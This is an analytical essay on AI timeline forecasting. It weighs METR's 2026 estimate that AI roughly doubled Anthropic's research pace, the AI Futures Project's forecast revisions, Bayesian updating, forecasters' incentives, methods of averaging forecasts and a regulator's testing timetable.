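His reason is serious, since every competitor would value a list of the methods that doubled a company's pace. But the redactions cover the claims that matter most for a forecast. Outsiders can see the growth of the index and argue about where to draw the lines, as dprkay did. They can't do the same for the claimed absence of obstacles, because Anthropic redacted that analysis, and they have little evidence for judging the 80% share. METR itself says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that people have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

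Anthropic also had money at stake. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors may like a company that improves its product twice as fast as before, but Anthropic's public statements that summer had been more cautious than METR's conclusions.

### Twice as fast, or not yet

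*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report as saying that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) adds that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements. In September the company still hadn't found a sustained twofold speedup from AI, though thezvi recalls that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of 1.5 or more. Two months later, METR estimated the speedup at about twofold.

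Much of the apparent contradiction comes from definitions. Anthropic was comparing research with AI to the same research without it, while METR's twofold figure compares the present pace with an earlier one, whatever the cause. To compare the two, we need to count only AI's share of METR's increase. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, its effect is a factor of 1.8, or 1.74 if we divide the increase proportionally (2^0.8). The same calculations with the index's 1.9 give 1.72 and 1.67. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. All of these are below 2, so METR's central estimate is compatible with what Anthropic said.

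The dates explain more of the difference. Lifland and colleagues ran their simulation with an AI-attributable speedup of 1.2 for May and 1.7 for November. If the speedup grew at a steady rate between those months, it was about 1.4 in August and 1.5 in September, close to what Anthropic reported in September. The data differed too, because METR could include models that finished training after the August report.

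METR had read a private version of the August report, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. From the private version's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A reader who saw only the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", could easily have imagined 1.3. KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

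The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

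Other researchers asked whether the loop could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that it couldn't yet, and Naam estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. This is compatible with a doubled pace of progress. Suppose each year's worth of progress makes the next one take 2.5 times as much research, while AI becomes 1.5 times as helpful. If a company kept its staff and chips fixed, progress would slow to 60% of its former speed (1.5 divided by 2.5). If it also added enough staff and chips to multiply its research effort by 2.5, progress would run 1.5 times as fast. All of that acceleration would be due to AI, but the loop would still die out without new investment.

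METR found that Anthropic, a company in that position, was still increasing its training compute, but the growth hadn't sped up. To know whether the loop is self-sustaining, researchers would have to estimate how much harder the research has become, which they can't work out from the speed of progress alone.

### From a speedup to a date

To turn the 1.7-fold speedup into a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland and colleagues used several simple models alongside their simulation.

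| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported productivity keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of its own work keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each point on the index speeds up research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
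| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulated histories that match the 1.7 count | February 2027 |

The research taste model is a simplified version of the simulation. It assumes that AI gets better at choosing experiments at a constant rate and calculates when it will reach the level required for SAR. The model gives two dates only two months apart, July and September, one of which ignores uncertainty about the model's parameters. It leaves out any further speedup from automation, which would make the dates earlier.

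The date of full automation implied by Anthropic's automation ratings depends on the curve used to extend them. The share of work that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points in the six months to August. A linear extrapolation gives 51% in February 2027, 76% in August 2027 and 100% by early 2028. A linear extrapolation in log-odds, starting from 1%, gives 92% in February 2027. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended the same data and got dates between these extremes, with Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Claude may also lead tasks under supervision long before it can do them without a supervisor.

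Davidson's toy model reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if there is a "software-only singularity", in which better software keeps speeding up progress without any more chips (λ > β in the equation). The model is therefore useful for estimating how long an explosion would take, but not whether one will happen.

For the last method, the group ran its existing simulation many times with different parameters and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings, less than 4% of runs had a speedup of at least 1.7 by then. In the typical run that was kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That fits poorly with other evidence from the same autumn. METR's researchers had found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and Anthropic's staff described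 AI mainly as an assistant.

A better explanation may be that fast, cheap coding helps research more than the simulation allows. If so, AI could have produced the 1.7-fold speedup with mediocre judgement, and would have to improve further before a company could do without its researchers. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their model's error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required runs to have a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the forecast moved later, because the speedup had grown more slowly between May and November than in most of the surviving runs.

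Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they aren't independent of one another. Several rely on Anthropic's figures about itself, and the filtered simulation depends directly on METR's estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration throughout METR's range, the speedup factor from AI alone could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6. Lifland and colleagues assumed roughly the lower value for May, six months before the speedup that their simulation had to match.

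## Revising a forecast when evidence arrives

The AI Futures Project has published several forecasts since April 2025, most recently in November. The predicted dates first moved later, then somewhat earlier, and then, within three months, much earlier. The milestone being forecast also changed between publications, so readers who compare only the years will misjudge how much the group changed its forecast.

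### One group's dates

In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the group's scenario. In it, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The scenario's dates were earlier than the group members' own median forecasts.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the simulation that replaced the scenario's models in December 2025 put full automation of coding about three to five years later than those models did. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the simulation's central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own median for the automated coder was late 2029.

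The dates soon began to move back. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. In the subtitle, the group reminded readers that it had promised to revise "in both directions".

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates only slightly earlier but felt somewhat more confident, partly because they had found a better way to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. When they extended METR's time horizons, they were unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to use coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives a company's software engineers. They subtracted 1 from the uplift, so that no speedup counted as zero, and estimated how long the remainder would take to double. If engineers work 1.5 times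 as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5, and three doublings would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast.

Less than three months later, everyone who wrote the November post expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, provided companies didn't deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

| Published | Milestone | Date | Kind of date |
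|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | By early 2028 | Scenario |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 | Simulation |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 | Simulation |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), mid-2032 (Lifland) | Personal medians |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Personal medians |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) | Personal medians |
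| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 (all authors) | More likely than not |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Probability |

Lifland's median for SAR moved by about three years in three months. Kokotajlo's moved less because he had already given SAR even odds of arriving before 2029.

### How the press reported the changes

Some early coverage distinguished between the milestones. The Croatian news site tportal, relaying The Guardian, reported in January that the group now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in about 2034. The Japanese article gives the same dates but labels the automated coder "AGI" in its headline.

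By October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) had reported that Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The article confused two milestones, since 2027 was the year coding was automated in the scenario and 2034 was the simulation's date for superintelligence. Comparing them made a delay of about four years in automated coding look like a delay of seven. Neither date was Kokotajlo's median, which The Independent had reported in January as "around 2030". The article also left out the moves towards earlier dates in April and August.

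The press also gave different reasons for the delay. 一色 cites power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply, while Voss cites the practical limits of scaling. But the group attributed much of the change to smaller expected speedups from AI before coding is fully automated. Someone relying on the press might have watched for news about power stations, but the evidence that later changed the forecast was about how much AI helps researchers.

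In November the headlines shifted in the opposite direction. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. But the group's main forecast for 2027 was for SAR, a much narrower milestone. Even Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, a careful reply to the group, treats TED-AI as superintelligence, although the group counts superintelligence as a later milestone.

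### Why the result surprised the group

In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, implied less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's report. They put that speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Earlier in the year the scenario had looked too fast. In July the AI Futures Project raised its grade for overall progress from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace. At 65%, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected it to take even longer because it thought that, before counting AI's own help with research, companies' training compute and staff would grow more slowly. The grades averaged many measures, so progress could be behind the scenario overall while AI's contribution to research was ahead of it.

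Events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, and the group makes many predictions, so one such surprise doesn't prove that the simulation is wrong. But the speedup from AI is central to the simulation, so the group looked for a mistake. They tried different parameters and ways of modelling the process, in an analysis they call highly preliminary. One of their leading candidates for the mistake concerns coding by AI that falls just short of an automated coder. If each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index now adds more to the speedup than the last, as they infer, a forecaster could predict the index correctly and still expect too small a speedup.

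The group's December 2025 revision lowered the speedup it expected before full automation. If METR is right, that was a mistake, because within a year the speedup was larger than the group had thought plausible. Others also underestimated it. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

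### How far one report should move a belief

Bayes' rule can show whether a revision is about the right size. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to "strong feedback", meaning that AI already speeds up AI research a great deal. Her odds are 1 to 9. She thinks a report like METR's would have a 52% chance of appearing if feedback is strong and a 4% chance if it is weak. The report is therefore 13 times more likely under strong feedback, so she multiplies her odds by 13 to get 13 to 9, which is a probability of 13/22, or about 59%.

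This assumes that she can trust the measurement. Suppose there is an 11% chance that the scores would have shown a sharp acceleration whether feedback was strong or weak, perhaps because the company had tuned its models to the tests. The report then has a 57% chance of appearing under strong feedback (11% plus 52% of the other 89%) and about a 15% chance under weak feedback. The ratio falls from 13 to about 4, her odds become 4 to 9, and her probability is 31%. A small chance of misleading scores matters this much because she had thought the report would be very unlikely under weak feedback.

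Her starting belief matters as well.

| Belief in strong feedback before the report | After, if the ratio is 13 | After, if the ratio is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 31% |
| 30% | 85% | 63% |
| 60% | 95% | 86% |

Two people can trust the same report equally and still disagree widely after reading it. Someone whose forecast ends up at 31% has still taken the evidence into account.

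Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Suppose the forecaster's ratio for that document was 4, which took her from 10% to 31%, and her ratio for both documents together is 13. METR's report then multiplies her odds by only 3.25 (13 divided by 4), which takes her to 59%. If she multiplied by the full 13 instead, she would count Anthropic's document twice and reach 85%.

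Mowshowitz says he made only minor changes to his forecast after METR's report because he had already made major ones in response to what the companies had said. On thezvi, he asks whether people needed METR's staff to confirm those statements before they would believe them. He thinks people should have made many of November's large revisions months earlier, but he worries that some people went too far.

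### Revisions that a forecaster can predict

If a forecaster knows that next month's evidence will raise her probability, she should raise it now. Before the report appeared, the forecaster in the trusted-measurement example gave it an 8.8% chance of appearing, which is 52% of 10% plus 4% of 90%. Her probability would rise to 59% if it appeared and fall to 5.3% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, those outcomes average to the 10% she started with, because the small chance of a large rise balances the more likely small fall.

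A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that a forecaster reacts too slowly. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, is an example. Her 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when AI companies would have that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report's estimate centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved her date to 2040. About a month after making her January 2026 forecasts for software, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that they were much too conservative. The date that surveyed researchers give for high-level machine intelligence has also moved earlier in every AI Impacts survey since the first.

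The AI Futures Project has moved its dates earlier three times in a row, after moving them later once. This is weak evidence of a bias, because three revisions in a row would go the same way one time in four even if each were equally likely to go either way. Different forecasters' revisions also aren't independent of each other, because forecasters all react to the same new models and reports.

The rule applies to the probability that something happens by a fixed date, not to a median date, which often moves later simply because time passes. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving each year. The median is always 3.1 years away, so each year without the milestone moves the median date one year later. The chance of arrival within the first three years starts at 49%. After one year, it becomes 100% if the milestone has arrived and 36% if it hasn't, and the weighted average is still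 49%.

This effect may partly explain why the median forecast for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while the AI Futures Project moved its forecast later and then earlier again. In late July the Metaculus median was August 2028, and the median for the site's stricter "first general AI system" was October 2032. The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system to pass four set tests, including a Turing test and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI could therefore advance quickly in coding and research without any system passing all four. Both medians predate METR's report, so they don't show how the site's forecasters reacted to it.

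### Forecasters who moved little

Tadepalli at first accepted most of METR's findings but later became less comfortable with them. He points out that the report measures how much AI speeds up AI research and contains no evidence about whether an automated researcher would quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field. People who forecast late dates often doubt that step, because AI might need data from other fields that research inside an AI company can't supply. This objection affects the forecast for TED-AI much more than for SAR.

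He also doubts how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. If experimental compute had grown to twice its usual level, a model by Greenblatt implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in how much AI helps. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He expects experimental compute to be roughly as important as AI's help. But on a log scale, a factor of 1.24 accounts for only about a third of a 1.9-fold acceleration. To account for half, experimental compute would have to have grown to more than twice its usual level.

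Tadepalli's best evidence comes from OpenAI. He had earlier assumed that AI made each researcher seven times as fast, for an overall speedup of about 1.6, in order to explain METR's result mainly by AI's help. He then worked out that, under that assumption, a company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

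The alternative in that survey was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so the answers cover nearly the same period as METR's measurement. But they describe the median researcher at a different company. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If the heaviest users produce an unusually large share of the progress, the median answer understates AI's effect.

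Naam also kept his view after METR's report, citing the short task lengths inside OpenAI and Google. But OpenAI's publication also contains evidence of fast improvement. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A forecaster who treats the short task lengths as evidence for slow progress should also treat this rise as evidence against slow progress.

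A forecaster can also accept METR's report, use much of the AI Futures Project's method and still arrive at a later date. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) splits research taste into two skills. One is judging which small experiments will still work at full scale, which AI can practise because the results are measurable. The other is judging whether a good score reflects real value, which is much harder to check. His model puts TED-AI in June 2027 if both skills improve at the same rate, and 20 months later, in February 2029, if the second improves at a sixth of that rate. METR's report doesn't test how the two rates compare.

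Others think there is too little public evidence to revise a forecast much in either direction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Cotra, who expects very fast progress, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

### Reasons and news

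When forecasters say which assumption they got wrong, others can check whether the revision is reasonable. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt writes that he had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. He now thinks it is about 20 times as long. He therefore concludes that AI is further along and more useful than he had thought, and he also expects faster progress this year. Readers who disagree can dispute the new estimate or the conclusions he draws from it.

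Forecasters should also revise less when a measurement is less reliable. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier. But the measurement was so noisy that, as Lee pointed out, the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. A proportionate response was to raise the probability of faster progress slightly and wait for the next few models, rather than immediately halve the forecast doubling time.

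The November post does fairly well by these standards. It identifies the evidence that moved the forecasters most, gives the earlier forecast which that evidence contradicted, and compares several methods. But the forecasters changed their dates within five days of METR's report, before they had found the fault in their simulation. They say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made some modelling errors. The revision also depends heavily on one measurement at one company.

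Tadepalli calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". One way to test for this is to ask forecasters beforehand how they would respond to the opposite result. If METR repeated its Anthropic study at Google and found that AI sped up progress by a factor of only 1.1, anyone who had moved their SAR forecast from 2030 to 2027 because of the first study should move it at least part of the way back.

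## Weighing forecasters who disagree

After METR's November report, Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, while Naam and Tadepalli still expected slower progress. Readers who can't check the evidence have to decide how far to trust each forecaster. Almost everyone who forecasts AI has something to gain from a particular answer, so many people consider motives first. A motive shows only which way a forecast might be biased. To find out whether it is biased, we have to compare forecasts with results, or what forecasters say in public with what they say in private.

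### Company staff

People inside AI companies have the most evidence. As thezvi points out, outsiders who saw only public models could mistake Anthropic's faster pace for a single jump.

The companies also raise money on expected progress. When METR's report appeared, Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, in what ETV Bharat said could be the biggest initial public offering ever. Sarma and colleagues describe two cases in which a company's interests may have affected the evidence itself. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Meta had tuned the version of Llama 4 Maverick it submitted to a public leaderboard for conversation, and that version differed substantially from the one it released. The first case doesn't prove that o3's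 score was inflated, but both are good reasons to prefer tests that outsiders run.

A company can also have reasons to understate progress. A high estimate of acceleration could expose Anthropic to criticism or new obligations under its safety policy. METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the pace.

Employees of AI companies probably overestimate how much AI raises their productivity, but their financial stake may explain little of the error. In Anthropic's survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, though The Decoder reports that the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The programmers in METR's first randomised trial had no such stake, and they too believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. This is a reason to discount such estimates even when nobody has a motive to exaggerate.

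The leaders' short-term promises have been only slightly too early, so a modest correction seems fair. That record is weak evidence of how accurate their dates for AGI are.

### Who chooses to work on AI

People who expect AGI soon may also be common in AI companies because they are more likely to apply. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within five years. If 30% of them join AI companies, compared with 10% of the others, the companies hire 60 people who expect AGI within five years and 80 who don't. About 43% of the companies' staff then hold this view, compared with 20% of the whole group, even though nobody has learned anything from working there. Among those who don't join, the share falls to 16%.

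The same thing can happen with safety research, which attracts people who think dangerous AI is near. If people inside companies give earlier dates in a survey, we can't tell from that alone whether they do so because they have seen secret evidence or because of who gets hired. It would help to ask them what they believed before they joined and whether they changed their minds afterwards.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers some evidence that specialists are too hopeful about their own fields. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI but less accurate in climate technology.

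| Result in 2024 | Experts' median forecast | Superforecasters' median forecast | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

These figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute, suggest another explanation for the AI experts' better results. The experts may have known more about AI, but they may instead have shared the usual enthusiasm of specialists and happened to work in a field that moved quickly. Two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right.

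### Outsiders and critics

University researchers usually have less money at stake than company staff, but most of them can't test unreleased models or find out how much computing power a company uses for experiments. Their independence therefore doesn't help much with questions that depend on this information.

METR has some of the advantages of both groups. According to ETV Bharat, it relies on donations, but Amodei had named it as a suitable organisation to place evaluators inside AI companies, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. But its published conclusion went further than Anthropic's public statements and surprised its own team. Neither fact proves the estimate right, but the team's surprise makes it more credible.

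Superforecasters have less of a stake in any particular date, since their reputations depend on being accurate. But they earned those reputations mostly on geopolitical questions, where it is often wise to expect little change. In the tournament, a rule that always predicted no change did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A habit of expecting little change, which helps on such questions, could explain why superforecasters underestimated AI more than the experts did, although nobody has tested this directly.

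Critics of AI companies have reputations and audiences too. A slowdown would support Marcus's long-standing case against relying on neural networks alone. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would make great progress in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", Todd reports. AI made that progress within about 14 months, which counts against Marcus's judgement on mathematics but doesn't resolve his broader objections.

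Many people who expect AGI soon know one another and read the same blogs. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. The field is so small that their own acknowledgements thank Kokotajlo and Cotra, whose forecasts they discuss, and Narayanan, who expects AI's effects to take decades.

Belonging to the same circle would be a problem if these forecasters tended to be wrong together, and in 2026 Greenblatt, METR's staff and the AI Futures Project all expected a smaller speedup from AI than METR later estimated. Outsiders usually suspect them of the opposite error. But several of these forecasters then revised their dates within days of reading the same report, so their agreement in November is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

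### What a good record can show

One way to avoid arguing about motives is to trust the forecasters with the best records. To test whether this would help with long-term questions, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who worried a great deal about the long term had been neither clearly better nor clearly worse at short-term forecasting than people who worried little.

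So neither side can claim that the accurate forecasters agree with it. But the result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-term questions, because nobody yet knows which long-term estimates are right. It also concerns risks rather than dates, and someone who expects AGI as early as 2029 may still think it will be safe.

The test could also have missed a real link. Among tournament groups such as superforecasters and specialists, the most and least accurate differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. With 169 participants, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. If half of the variation in accuracy scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and long-term views would be measured as about 0.14, which the institute would probably not have detected.

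A forecaster's track record is more useful when the new question resembles those they have already answered. Someone who predicted benchmark scores well in 2025 deserves extra weight when predicting scores in 2027. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters, because the researchers' expertise is in the subject and the superforecasters' is in forecasting.

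More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters, but if he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times as much as the experts (99% against 91%), which is almost no evidence in their favour.

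### Combining two forecasts

A reader who can't tell which forecaster is better can combine their forecasts. If one forecaster gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 10%, the simple average is 45%.

The geometric mean of the odds, the method that Adamczewski couldn't use on the AI Impacts surveys, gives a slightly lower answer. As odds, 80% is 4 and 10% is 1/9. Their geometric mean is √(4 × 1/9), or 2/3, which converts back to a probability of (2/3) / (1 + 2/3), or 40%.

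The choice between the two methods usually matters less than how much weight each person gets.

| Weight on the person who says 80% | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62.5% | 62% |
| 50% | 45% | 40% |
| 25% | 27.5% | 21% |

The two ways of averaging forecasts differ most when one answer is extreme. If one forecaster said 80% and the doubter said 1% instead of 10%, the equally weighted average would be 40.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds would give a probability of only 17%.

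Combining forecasts generally helps because individual errors partly cancel out. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. Experts and superforecasters both thought AI was very unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, so any average of their forecasts was also much too low.

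### When an average misleads

The two people may be forecasting different things. If the 80% is for a Superhuman AI Researcher and the 10% is for the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, then their average, 45%, is not an estimate of the probability of either. The two may even agree. If AGI can arrive only after a Superhuman AI Researcher, one person could give the first milestone 80% and, if it is reached, give AGI a one in eight chance of following by 2030, which makes 10% overall.

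Averaging also ignores whether forecasters have seen the same evidence. Suppose two people both start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each sees evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Both are now at 50%, and so is their average. If they saw the same evidence, 50% is right. But if each saw independent evidence, someone who knew both pieces would multiply the original odds by 16 and arrive at 80%.

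Shared evidence can also give one opinion too much weight. If seven of ten forecasters say 80% after reading the same report, and three who worked separately say 10%, the plain average is 59%. Counting the seven as a single forecaster lowers it to 27.5%. The right figure is probably somewhere between, because people who read the same report may still draw on different knowledge to interpret it.

Finally, forecasters may disagree because they have different models of the world. Suppose the person who says 80% believes that AI will help researchers build better AI, which will help them even more, and the person who says 10% believes that the need for chips and experiments will limit this process. If the two models seem equally likely, 45% is a reasonable probability to bet on. But it is a poor guide to what to prepare for, because neither model predicts a world halfway between the two.

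It is more useful to keep the two models separate and look for evidence that would distinguish them, because a single figure of 45% doesn't show how far new evidence should move it. Suppose the fast model gives a 60% chance that a company will report in 2027 that AI runs most of its research unsupervised, and the slow model gives 5%. If the report appears, the probability that the fast model is right rises from 50% to 92%, and the combined chance of the milestone rises from 45% to about 75%. If it doesn't appear, the fast model's probability falls to 30% and the combined chance to about 31%.

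More data may not settle all of these disagreements. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI forecasting may be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't share standards for what counts as evidence.

### A regulator's timetable

People who have to act can't wait for forecasters to agree. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. It treats a wide range of paths to 2030 as plausible, in which progress slows or levels off, continues at its current pace or speeds up dramatically. It doesn't offer a single probability distribution that a government could use to calculate the best policy.

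The government can instead follow Lempert, Popper and Bankes and look for an action that does reasonably well in each case. Suppose a regulator must decide when to require outside testing of AI systems that companies use only internally. It could impose full rules now, wait until the danger is clear, or prepare now and bring in the rules when certain indicators appear. The table gives invented costs for two cases, including the harm from AI and the cost of the rules.

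| Choice | AI takes over most AI research by 2030 | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Full rules now | 20 | 40 |
| Wait | 100 | 5 |
| Prepare now, rules later | 35 | 10 |

If AI progresses slowly, early rules have serious drawbacks for reasons that Sarma and colleagues describe. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, badly designed rules can hold back useful applications, and nobody can measure how much research the rules prevent. Preparation has fewer drawbacks because skilled staff and good tests are useful at any pace.

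With these costs, preparing has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of the fast case is between about 7% and 67%. The regulator would prepare whether it used the doubter's forecast of 10% or either of the averages, 40% and 45%, so it wouldn't have to choose between them. Only someone who trusted the 80% forecast would want full rules immediately.

The plan depends on acting quickly once the indicators appear. If delays in writing and approving the rules raised the loss from preparing in the fast case from 35 to 80, preparing would be the best choice only if the probability of that case were between 20% and 33%. At 40%, full rules now would be better. A regulator unsure of the forecast should therefore try to shorten its own delays, which it can control.

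It could follow a timetable like this one.

| When | What the regulator does |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Hires evaluators, drafts the rules and requires companies to keep records of how they use AI in research |
| Every three months | Checks the indicators |
| Within 60 days of an indicator appearing | Reviews the evidence and brings in the rules, or publishes its reasons for not doing so |
| Three years after the rules begin | Renews the rules or lets them lapse |

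Sarma and colleagues suggest two suitable indicators: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both may be close. By November, METR was measuring tasks of about a working week, and Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. The regulator would have to decide in advance whether work that Claude leads under supervision counts as automated, because companies and critics will disagree once the answer matters.

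Quarterly checks make sense if AI's time horizon doubles every four months, because it would then grow eightfold between annual reviews. The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, needed two updates that autumn because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly schedule.

Sarma and colleagues advise against making rules take effect automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but policy hardly changed, partly because people couldn't agree in advance on what passing them would mean. A compulsory review leaves room for judgement, but a regulator with that freedom may well not act, so under the timetable it must explain any delay in public.

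The record-keeping and the expiry date both keep options open. Records are easy to keep but may be impossible to reconstruct later, and rules that expire are easier to correct than permanent ones. Other policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues think help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, provided governments have already built the system to deliver it, which takes years.

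The regulator's choice can also change what happens. A forecast that AI will probably take over AI research by 2030 doesn't show how much outside testing would change that probability or reduce the harm. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an event with and without a particular rule. Publishing a forecast can change the outcome too. Moore's law began as an observation about the growth of computer chips, but manufacturers then used it as a target because they feared falling behind competitors who kept to it.

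### Broad forecasts and inaction

The best argument for a broad distribution is that informed people disagree about which model to use, and past forecasts have been both too early and too late. Anyone who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive in 2027, or that it is decades away, has to be confident about whether AI's recent acceleration will continue. A broad forecast is also easier to update when news arrives, because it gives some probability to outcomes that are almost impossible under a narrow one.

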